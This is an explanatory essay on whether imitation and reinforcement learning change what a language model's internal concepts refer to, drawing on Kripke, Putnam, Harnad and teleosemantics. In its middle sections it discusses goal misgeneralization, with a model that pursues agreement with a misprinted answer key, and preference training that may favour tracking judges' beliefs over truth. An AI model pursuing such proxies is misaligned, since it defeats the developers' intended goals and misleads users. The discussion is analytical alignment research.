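# How imitation and interaction shape what an AI model's concepts refer to

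## The two training signals and the question of reference

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict or copy text that others wrote. Later it writes its own text, and training makes the outputs that score well more likely. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the resulting internal states refer to anything in the world and, if so, what. This matters in practice because a developer who wants a model to aim at honest answers or working code needs its concepts of honesty and working code to refer to those things, rather than to something that happened to accompany them during training.

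Below, imitation means learning by predicting or copying a record of what others said or did. Interaction means learning from the results of the system's own actions.

### The stages and their formulas

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training sequence. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each token in a corpus from the tokens before it, and the corpus can contain trillions of tokens. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning on a much smaller set of example answers written by people or stronger models. Last comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which a grader scores the model's own outputs. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks a sum or runs code.

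Pretraining minimises the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, *u<sub>i</sub>* for the *i*-th token of the text, and *k* for the number of earlier tokens the network receives. Only the probability of the token the writer actually used enters the sum. If the network gave that token a probability of 0.25, it adds 1.39 to the loss; at 0.5 it would add 0.69. Whatever the network would have guessed, the next prediction starts again from the writer's token. During pretraining the network therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning keeps this loss and changes the text.

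RL starts from a different quantity, the average score of the outputs that the model itself produces:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* a complete output, π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) the model's probability of producing that output, and *R* the grader's score. To raise *J*, training needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest. The gradient of any probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the sum into an average over sampled outputs:

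$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the basic algorithm that estimates it from samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it for the general case, in which an environment responds to each action. The terms that describe the environment drop out because they do not depend on the weights. The update also includes only the grader's score, not how the grader arrived at it.

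Suppose now that the score is always 0 or 1. A prompt asks for 17 × 6, the model answers ten times, and three of the answers are 102. The seven failures contribute nothing, since their gradients carry a factor of zero. What remains is the average gradient of log π over the three correct answers, times three tenths. In general,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = P(R=1)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, R=1\big]$$

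The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the next-token loss is the negative of that sum. So an RL step with a 0/1 score raises the likelihood of the model's own successful outputs, in the same direction as a supervised fine-tuning step on those outputs. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves the identity for sequences of actions in general.

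The identity holds only for fresh samples. Russo notes that once the weights have moved, further steps on the same batch are steps toward a frozen target and no longer follow the policy gradient. The two objectives also weight prompts differently. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if *p* is the model's success rate on a prompt, maximising the likelihood of success multiplies that prompt's gradient by 1/*p*, while ordinary RL does not. Under the likelihood objective, a problem the model solves once in a hundred tries gets a weight of 100 and one it solves half the time gets a weight of 2, while ordinary RL gives both a weight of 1. Practical algorithms also usually subtract an average score from each score, so that failed outputs become less likely. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the output leaves the average gradient unchanged, though it changes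 the gradient from any single batch.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared fine-tuning and RL objectives with and without such negative examples. How much a model forgot depended mainly on the source of the data, and the negative examples had little effect. The tests measured forgetting, not reference, but the result is a reason not to treat reward as the only thing that changes when RL begins.

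### Two differences, four kinds of training

The two signals differ in who produced the data and in what counts as success. These two factors can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Success is an accurate prediction | Success is a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | Pretraining; supervised fine-tuning | Offline RL |
| The system's own actions | Predictive models of the system's own experience | Online RL |

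Offline RL learns from a fixed record of actions and their outcomes, without trying anything new. The border with imitation is thin here. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common method that copies the recorded actions but gives each example a weight. Equal weights make it plain copying. If the weight is 1 for examples whose outcome passed a threshold and 0 for the rest, the same procedure learns only from the successes. (The record need not come from people. Another program's behaviour will do, and the table simplifies on this point.)

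The lower left cell is the least familiar. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, trained language models to act in eight environments, among them websites and simulated households. At each step of an expert's demonstration the model proposed actions of its own, the researchers executed them, and the model then learned to predict what followed:

$$L = -\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

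with *s* the situation, *a* the model's action and *s′* the situation that resulted. A model learning to book flights might enter an invalid date and learn to predict the error message. No score enters this loss. What the training is meant to build is a world model, an internal representation of the state of an environment and how it changes. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned on the expert's actions, so their full recipe uses both cells on the left. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) dropped the expert and took all its data from the model's own attempts, but kept only the highest-scoring of four attempts at each task. A reward thus decided which experiences the model learned to predict. Real training runs seldom stay inside one cell.

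A pretrained model and the same model after online RL are in diagonally opposite cells of the table. They differ in both the source of the data and the criterion of success, so a difference between them could come from either. To credit a change in the model's concepts to reward, one would want to compare models along the bottom row, where only the criterion differs. Crediting the change to acting would call for a comparison down one of the columns, where only the source of the data differs. Few experiments make either comparison.

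RL from human feedback, the method that turned early language models into usable assistants, is a mixed case. People first compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model *r* to those choices with a formula that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

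where the left side is the probability that a person prefers *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>2</sub>, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores predict an even split; a lead of one point predicts that people choose the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time. This first step is imitation, since the reward model learns to predict a record of human choices. In the second step the language model produces its own outputs and the reward model scores them, which is online RL.

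Human text also influences reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because most versions penalize the model for drifting from its state before RL, which came from training on human text. Some versions involve people more than others during training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an offline form, which uses only comparisons collected beforehand, from an online form, which gathers new ones during training. In the offline form, nobody judges the outputs the model produces late in training, so the grader extrapolates from judgements about other outputs. RL with a checking program is a cleaner case of interaction because the score depends on whether the code ran or the sum was correct, although people still wrote the checker.

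### Representation, reference and grounding

None of this yet settles what a model's internal states are about. Here, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses for that reason. Researchers usually look for representations with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from the network's activations, which are the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. If a probe can tell from the activations whether a sentence mentions a French city, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. Probes often find a single direction in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

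Reference is the relation between a word or representation and the thing or property it is about. It requires more than carrying information. A state that becomes active at the sight of a dog may also become active at the sight of a fox in bad light, so it carries information about a wider class that includes both dogs and dimly lit foxes. The response to the fox is a mistake if the state refers only to dogs, but not if it refers to the wider class. Theories of reference propose what determines which of these the state refers to.

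Grounding is whatever connects a system's representations to the world and not only to one another. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagines someone who must learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more Chinese characters. This is hard but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists have deciphered dead languages. Harnad argues that they could do so because they already had a first language and experience of the world. In his second version, the learner has neither and must learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. A reader can interpret the program's output, but its meaning is then "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

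Harnad proposed grounding words in perception. In his account, internal copies of what reaches the senses let a creature tell one horse from another. Learned detectors for the features that separate horses from donkeys let it identify a horse, and the name "horse" attaches to the detector. Words for things the creature has never encountered can then get their meaning from combinations of names that are already grounded. His 1990 argument was aimed at programs that manipulate arbitrary tokens by explicit rules, not at neural networks as such, since he thought networks were a natural candidate for learning the detectors.

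A language model is a network that learns from text alone, and it falls between the two. Its internal vectors are not arbitrary in the way dictionary characters are. The vectors for "coffee" and "tea" end up close together because people drink, sip and brew both. But these distances only relate vectors to other vectors. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that Harnad's problem therefore returns for these systems in a new form. They distinguish five things that researchers have called grounding (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) and hold that only referential grounding, the connection between a state and what it picks out, is central to the problem. Against Harnad, they argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In their view, referential grounding depends on a state's causal history, including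 its selection history, which is the process of learning or evolution that kept the state because of what it did. They think RL from human feedback can supply the right kind of history.

### What a goal takes from its concepts

A system that aims to give correct answers needs an internal state that stands for correctness, and it aims at whatever that state refers to. If the state refers to something other than correctness, the system aims at that instead, no matter how well it behaved in training.

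Suppose that the model that learned 17 × 6 had a grader that compared each answer with an answer key free of misprints. Training has left the model with a state, *C*, that becomes active when a draft answer is correct, and the model gives the answers for which *C* is active. In training, drafts were correct exactly when they matched the key, so *C* could refer to correctness or to agreement with the key. Both readings predict the same outputs, scores and weight updates, and a probe trained to find "correct" on these examples is equally a probe for "matches the key". Now suppose that a misprint in the key gives 17 × 6 as 112, and that the model has seen evidence of the misprint. The model answers 102 and loses the point if *C* refers to correctness, but answers 112 if *C* refers to agreement with the key. In the second case, agreement with the key is a proxy, something that accompanied the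 intended goal in training but can differ from it in other conditions. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a model competently pursues such a proxy in new conditions.

Russo gives an exact result on a separate question, how much a proxy distorts the training itself. When a system imitates the actions that met a substitute criterion, its gain on the true objective depends on how sharply the substitute separates good actions from bad and how well it correlates with the true objective. Russo gives the example of a choice among 100 gambles, where 99 pay 0.5 on average but vary widely, and one reliably pays about 0.9. Counting only fairly high payouts as successes picks out the good gamble faster than using the true payouts. If the bar is too high, the procedure favours the volatile gambles and performance falls. With a clean answer key, the correlation is perfect, so the score cannot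 distinguish the two candidates.

Text might teach a network the difference between being correct and matching the answer key. People complain in writing about misprinted answer keys, so a network that learned the word "correct" from such text was trained on cases where the two differ. This is a reason to suspect that the source of training matters to reference, but it is a weak one until it is clear that the state reinforcement learning relies on is the same state that pretraining attached to the word.

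Most discussions of the subject mix three questions: whether a model's internal states refer to anything or people merely interpret them that way, what the states refer to if they do refer (correctness, say, or agreement with a key), and whether changing the training signal changes the answer. A reader persuaded by Harnad's dictionary argument will say that a model trained only to predict text refers to nothing, but can still think that reference begins with RL. Someone who holds that pretraining already ties *C* to correctness can think either that RL preserves this tie and only makes some outputs more frequent, or that RL makes *C* refer to agreement with the key instead. Both views are compatible with a probe that reads correctness equally well before and after RL on a clean key.

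## Reference inherited from human text

Harnad's dictionary argument assumes that a learner who has only words has nothing that connects them to the world. Since the 1970s, many philosophers of language have held that ordinary speakers often have little more than a word to go on and still refer to things with it. If they are right, a model trained only to predict text could produce words that refer before any reinforcement learning.

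### How little a speaker has to know

An older theory, which the philosopher Saul Kripke attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, holds that a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker associates with it. "Napoleon", for example, might refer to whoever lost at Waterloo. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke attacked this theory with cases in which the speaker's information is sparse or false. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives a short example. Luke, a logic student, first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a single sentence, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats the claim in a text message, but Kurt Gödel proved the result. If Luke's "Peano" referred to whoever fits his information, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. But the message is false, because Luke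 is referring to Peano, despite knowing nothing of substance about him.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), divides Kripke's alternative into two parts. Someone first fixes the reference of a name, either by naming something present or by stipulating that the name applies to whatever fits a description. Other people then pick up the name from one another, and each use inherits its reference from earlier uses, in a chain that leads back to the thing named.

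Hilary Putnam made a similar case for general words. Most English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet someone who points at an elm and calls it a beech has said something false, so "beech" refers to beeches even when that person uses it. Putnam argued that this is because ordinary speakers defer to people who can tell the trees apart. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word still referred to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. The view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind is called externalism.

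### Text with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models using another of Putnam's examples. Suppose ants crawling over sand happen to trace the shape of Luke's sentence. Their tracks are not about Peano. Luke's message is about Peano, even though he knows almost nothing about him, because he got the name from people whose use of it leads back to Peano. A language model trained on the sentence Luke read got the name from the same people. A sceptic will say that the model received only the forms of words, and that form cannot determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that people had already used these forms to refer, and that this history determines the reference even if the model has no access to it. Luke also has no access to the true history of "Peano".

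They leave open whether a model belongs to the community that uses the name, though they think its ordinary-looking conversation counts in favour. They end with the example of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves, and who learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably grant that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. But Izzy wants things, and people answer him, so he learns partly by interacting through text, whereas a network in pretraining never sends anyone a message. The example is therefore good evidence that reference does not require eyes or hands, but weaker evidence that imitation alone is enough.

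The best-known argument on the other side comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens to two English speakers on separate islands. It learns to predict their replies so well that it can cut the cable and take the place of one of them. The octopus has never been on land, so in Bender and Koller's view it does not know what "coconut" means. When the other islander asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that any system trained only on linguistic form also does not know what words mean.

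The prediction about behaviour now looks wrong, since current models give sensible answers to such requests. On meaning, Koch objects that the story relies on a condition from the description theory, that a speaker must be able to pick out what a word stands for. The Peano and elm cases show people referring without that ability. Mandelkern and Linzen also point out that Bender and Koller mainly argue that a system cannot learn how words relate to things, which leaves open whether its words have that relation. An octopus that would not recognise a bear could still produce a "bear" that refers to bears. This supports only a modest conclusion for externalists, though, because reference of this sort implies very little competence. Luke, for example, can refer to Peano but could not pick him out of a photograph.

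### Whether the chain needs an intention

According to Kripke, someone who learns a name from another person inherits its reference only if they intend to use it to refer to the same thing. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not refer to the emperor when calling the aardvark. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) think that language models don't meet this condition. They argue more broadly that the models' outputs have no literal meaning, because words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and language models have no intentions of the right kind.

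Hattangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sporting equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determined which word "bat" she used, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it as the other. They then argue more generally that any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something about the speaker must determine which one is in use. The intention need not be conscious, as long as Sita's concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the equipment, explains why she spoke.

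For the second premise, they note that a model assigns "bat" the same vector whichever thing the word stands for, but this is true only at the input. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that later layers revise each word's vector based on the words around it. "Bat" therefore ends up with a different vector after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. This may not amount to having two concepts, but the model can tell the uses apart.

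Hattangadi and Schoubye also accept, perhaps more importantly, that a speaker can inherit a word's meaning without knowing what it is. Suppose Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which sort of bat the speaker means, and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. On their view, her word means whatever the earlier speaker meant, although she could not say what that was. They consider such cases rare among people, but a language model might be in this position all the time. It would still need to defer to some speakers rather than others, since its training text uses "Napoleon" for both the emperor and the pig in George Orwell's *Animal Farm*. Context might determine which speakers it defers to. After a mention of Snowball and the windmill, the model's prediction is presumably influenced most by uses of the name for the pig.

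Koch accepts that inheritance needs something to keep later uses in line with earlier ones, but denies that this must be an intention. On his account, people who are learning a name secure continuity by intending to use it as others do. Once the name is familiar they use it automatically, and it is enough that they don't intend to depart from its usual reference. In a language model, pretraining secures continuity by building the network to use words as its texts do. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, called this argument "needlessly controversial", partly because networks and people process words so differently. Koch replied, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, that the mechanism doesn't matter. Kripke needed the intention to exclude people who take a name and use it for something else, and Koch thinks that a system built to continue existing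 usage cannot do this. According to Millière and Buckner, Jessica Pepp drops the requirement altogether and allows mechanical repetition to transmit reference.

The aardvark example shows that an intention to deviate breaks the chain, but not that the lack of any intention does. A photocopier has no intentions, yet Hattangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the book means, because the copier preserves the text. If copying can transmit meaning without an intention, the dispute is about whether a language model preserves the meaning of its sources, as a copier does, or loses it, as a careless scribe might.

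### Libraries, librarians and new names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine how far the comparison with copying can go. A library passes on what people have written. A librarian, unlike a library, has beliefs, desires and intentions, and can add something new. Lederman and Mahowald use the name bibliotechnism for the view that language models are like libraries, and they trace this view to the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, a model's words can have only derivative meaning, inherited from words that someone with intentions produced.

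An obvious difficulty is that models mostly write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald approach it by considering simpler programs. One program draws single words at random from a corpus. Each word refers because it is copied from somebody's use, but if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string would no more be a statement than the same words formed by chance in a sand dune. Another program takes a real sentence and replaces the name in it. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

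They propose that intelligibility is what carries over from a language model's training text to its output. Grammar would not be enough, since a sentence can be grammatical and still be nonsense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Their rough test is to ask what a model that produces intelligible text would have produced if its training text had been gibberish, and the answer is presumably gibberish.

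Hattangadi and Schoubye reply with an imaginary language, English*, which has the syntax of English but a very different interpretation. If the texts had the same statistics, a model trained on English* would have the same weights as one trained on English and give the same outputs. They conclude that models are not sensitive to intelligibility. But speakers of English* would understand both the training texts and the outputs, so the example changes what the text means without making it unintelligible. An externalist would expect the words of identical networks to refer to different things here, as the words of identical speakers do in the Twin Earth thought experiment.

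New names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for the person and give true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Maximilien Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model had no earlier use to copy. In a second task, a model makes a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, so the things it names are new too. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models could do this and did not test it. Coding models now do something similar when they name a new function and then call it correctly.

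If a library-like system cannot refer on its own, some person's intentions have to supply the reference of the new name. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **People who gave feedback during RLHF.** Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could also coin names, though they offer this as a conjecture.
- **The model's builders.** *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes this route and derives the meaning of outputs from design intention. Lederman and Mahowald object that one team might build a network to measure sentence probabilities and another might build the same network as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's words meant anything.
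- **The user who wrote the prompt.** A random generator could have produced the same prompt by chance, and the answer would seem to refer just as well.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising option, but a reader can equally find a sentence in marks that the wind made.

Kripke's theory gives the library view another way to explain how a new name can refer, since a description can fix the name's reference. "Marion Starlight" might refer to whoever best fits the listed facts, and the words that state those facts could inherit their meaning in the ordinary way. However, much of the description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the Committee and died on the same day as Robespierre. If the name refers to Robespierre alone, the reason may lie in whatever model state produced the description. Stipulating what a name stands for also seems to require an intention.

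Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model may have intentions after all. They appeal to interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They claim only that coined names are some evidence for such states, and anyone who rejects interpretationism will find that evidence weak. Still, coined names show that a view based purely on copying cannot fully explain reference, because earlier uses can explain why "Robespierre" refers to Robespierre but not why "Marion Starlight" refers to Marion Starlight.

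### Meaning from structure

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill proposed a different defence of models trained on text in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They draw on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a web of other concepts and the inferences between them. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent in the world. People use this web when they write, so text is rich evidence about it, and a neural network could learn it by predicting text.

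The trouble begins when one asks what the web is about. The mathematician Max Newman raised the general problem in 1928, against Russell's claim that physics reveals only the structure of the physical world. Let *N* be a set of internal states with a relation *R* between them, and let *W* be any collection of things with the same number of members. Pair each state with one thing by a function *f*, and define a relation on the things by

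$$R_W = \{(f(a), f(b)) : (a,b) \in R\}$$

Now *W* has exactly the same structure as *N*. Suppose a network has states for coffee, tea and cup, and a relation that links coffee to cup and tea to cup. We can pair coffee with the Moon, tea with Peano and cup with the Eiffel Tower. A relation that links the Moon to the tower and Peano to the tower then completes the match. This relation is contrived, but nothing in the structure rules it out. A richer web doesn't rule out such matches either, because the same construction works for a web of any size.

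Hattangadi and Schoubye make a related objection about the word "and", which is the sort of word the theory should handle best. Its role is to let us infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". An electronic AND gate has the same structure, since its output is high only when both inputs are high, but nothing about the gate makes it a device for joining statements. One can even read the same gate as "or" by letting high voltage stand for false and low for true.

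A theory has to add something besides structure to exclude the contrived matches. It might require natural relations, or causal links between at least some states and things. Block's original version of conceptual role semantics included links to perception and action, which Millière and Buckner note a language model does not have in any straightforward sense. A language model does have a causal link to things through its training text, but appealing to that link is the externalist's answer again. Conceptual role is more useful for explaining how a model distinguishes concepts such as being correct and matching the key, even though structure alone does not determine what either is about.

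### Words after reinforcement learning

Suppose the model that answers 112 to 17 × 6, because the key contains a misprint, adds that this answer is correct. On Kripke's theory, the added statement is false, because even after reinforcement learning the model's word "correct" refers to correctness and not to agreement with the key. More generally, a word keeps its public referent through reinforcement learning as long as the model's use of it continues the use in human text. Koch defends inheritance for names and for what he calls paradigm terms, which Green describes as natural and social kind terms. Whether "correct" is a paradigm term is less clear than whether "water" is.

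That condition could fail. Koch credits pretraining with securing continuity, but he calls it a contingent feature of language models, since someone could train a system to depart from human usage. Gareth Evans's version of the causal theory also allows reference to change when nobody intends it to. For example, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and became the name of the island through a misunderstanding. For Evans, a name refers to the main causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. If his theory were extended from names to words like "correct", and a grader's key became the main source of what a model associates with that word, the word could come to refer to agreement with the key. On Kripke's version, a model that went on calling misprinted answers correct would just be making a mistake.

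State *C* drives the model's choice of answer, but neither version settles what *C* is about. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that reference can pass through a chain of use, but observes that the chain does not explain what internal organisation lets inherited reference guide behaviour. In people, too, what a word refers to can differ from what guides their behaviour. Suppose a woodcutter who cannot tell elms from beeches has orders to fell the elms. A forester has painted a red mark on every elm, so the woodcutter fells the marked trees. When he calls them elms, his word refers to elms, because he defers to the forester. But he chooses the trees by their paint, so if the forester marks a beech by mistake, he will fell it and call it an elm. We can tell whether he was after elms or marked trees only when he learns of the mistake, and we cannot predict which from the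 history of the word "elm".

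## Reference fixed by what training selected for

Teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, concerns the history of the internal state that guides the woodcutter's axe rather than the history of his word "elm". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions. In the most common version, an internal state is about whatever evolution or learning selected it to track. A language model gets its internal states from training, so on these theories changing the training signal should matter a great deal to what those states are about.

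### How a state can be wrong

Most versions borrow their account of function from biology. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they still exist because earlier hearts kept their owners alive by pumping, and the noise contributed nothing. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that thumps without pumping fails to perform its function. Nobody needs to have intended this, since the function depends only on what happened in the past.

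Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the idea to cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Evolution kept these cells because their activity carried information about edges that animals used to guide their behaviour. Carrying that information is therefore the cells' job, and they can fail at it. In the illusion called Kanizsa's triangle, people see the outline of a triangle that nobody drew. Edge cells may fire although there is no edge, and they then misrepresent the scene.

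Information alone did not determine whether a state that responds to both dogs and dimly lit foxes is in error when it responds to a fox. If the state persisted because it responded to dogs, it is about dogs, and its response to the fox is an error.

Selection need not take generations. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea also counts learning from feedback as a form of selection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses his work to argue that a system's states can acquire content once the system interacts with an environment, learns from feedback and settles into patterns of success and failure. This describes reinforcement learning well, but it is less clear that it describes a network that only predicts text, because that network's successes and failures all concern the next token.

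### What the frog's detector is about

The standard test case is a frog whose tongue shoots out when a detector in its visual system responds to something small and dark moving across its view. The detector also responds to a pellet from an airgun. Frogs with such detectors caught flies, ate and left descendants, so the detector has a function, but its content could be *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*, because these nearly always went together in the frog's habitat. A frog that snaps at a pellet has misperceived it if the content is *fly* or *food*, but if the content is *small dark moving thing*, the frog has perceived the pellet correctly and was just unlucky that it wasn't food.

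A separate difficulty is deciding which stage of the causal chain the detector is about. Light from the fly makes a pattern on the retina, which excites nerve cells that excite the detector. The detector carries information about every stage, so it could be about the pattern on the retina rather than anything at the pond. Settling this would still leave the choice between fly and food, because the same object is both. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces the indeterminacy objection to the philosopher Jerry Fodor in 1990 and lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to answer it.

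Fred Dretske had already discussed this problem in the 1980s, using the example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets steer the bacteria downwards, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. A bar magnet held above the water can draw them up to the surface, where they die. The internal magnets might then be misrepresenting where the safe water is, or correctly representing the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske thought that nothing in such a simple organism determines which description is right, but that learning can determine this in animals capable of it. If an animal can keep learning new cues for the same thing, its internal state cannot have the function of indicating any fixed list of cues, because the cues can change while the thing stays the same. This explains how the state can represent a distant thing rather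 than the nearer cues for it. It helps less in deciding whether the state represents flies or food, since the two occur together however many cues the animal learns.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske also described how learning creates content. Through learning, a state that already indicates something comes to control a movement because it indicates that thing, and so it acquires the function of indicating it. Dretske called this recruitment. A language model that goes through reinforcement learning after pretraining might be a good example, unlike the frog's reflex, which is inherited.

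In "Biosemantics" (1989), Ruth Millikan argues that a signal is about the condition that had to hold for the mechanisms that use it to do their job in the way that historically kept them in existence. The frog's tongue and stomach did their job only when the target was food. For Millikan, then, the frog's detector means food, rather than the target's darkness or the pattern on the retina, since neither of those fed the frog. By the same principle, the bacterium's magnet means oxygen-free water.

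Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), begins instead with what sets the detector off. A sensory detector's function is to respond to something, which means being caused by it. A fly's size, darkness and movement affect a frog's eye, but its nutritional value does not, so the content is *small dark moving thing*. Neander points out that the detector responds to the pattern on the retina as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, so the content concerns the object and not the retinal pattern.

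Shea looks for the correlation that most directly explains why a system succeeds at what selection or learning stabilised. A frog's snapping succeeded because something edible was there, so this approach favours food as what the frog's representation refers to. An explanation that mentioned only dark specks would have to add that the specks were usually edible. Shea accepts that some imprecision may remain in simple cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly think it is misguided to demand perfectly determinate content from these theories if they are treated as scientific explanations. Imprecision is easy to accept for a frog, but a developer needs to know whether a model aims at correct answers or at agreement with an answer key, and an imprecise theory may not distinguish the two.

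### The case for grounded language models

In the February 2026 version of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to refer to something in the world. First, the state must carry information about the thing because of an appropriate causal connection to it. Second, a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

A text-trained model meets the first condition through the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare it to someone who has read about enriched uranium but never been near any. That person's thoughts are still about uranium, and the model is one more link in the same chain of testimony. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) raises a difficulty for this in passing. People constantly write about things that are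 absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. But what people write about coconuts in general is much better evidence of what coconuts are like, and a model could use that correlation without any particular coconut being present.

The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function, and success at it depends only on text. An ultimate function is something the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. They need to show that training selects the model's states for an ultimate function like this.

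Their stronger argument concerns fine-tuning. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, without fitting a separate reward model. States that help produce true answers persist because they carry information about the facts, so a state that leads the model to a false answer has failed at its function. Even a model that often hallucinates can have states whose function is to track the facts.

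The model doesn't need to act in this example, because DPO can learn from a fixed set of comparisons. The states get their function from the criterion of success, not from the model producing its own data. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that supervised fine-tuning on instructions could also create functions that involve the world, since following an instruction often requires getting something right about the world. On their theory, then, whether training selects for accuracy or plausibility matters more than whether the model learns by imitation or interaction.

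The example also assumes that the judges prefer what is true, whereas real judges prefer what they believe to be true. Suppose they are right in 95 of 100 comparisons. A model using a state that tracks the truth would pick the preferred answer 95 times, while a model using a state that tracks the judges' beliefs would pick it all 100 times. A model trained on text about common misconceptions could have the belief-tracking state, and training would then favour that state. Even if only the truth-tracking state is available, it can also be described as tracking what judges usually believe, just as the state in the earlier example can be described as tracking either flies or food.

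The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that pretrained models are already impressive, so it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure like fine-tuning determined whether a model has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since simple animals have contentful states and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without any. Their reply seems right, and fine-tuning is also no longer marginal. In a 2026 post on the Brains blog, they note that it has become "more and more central" to what models can do.

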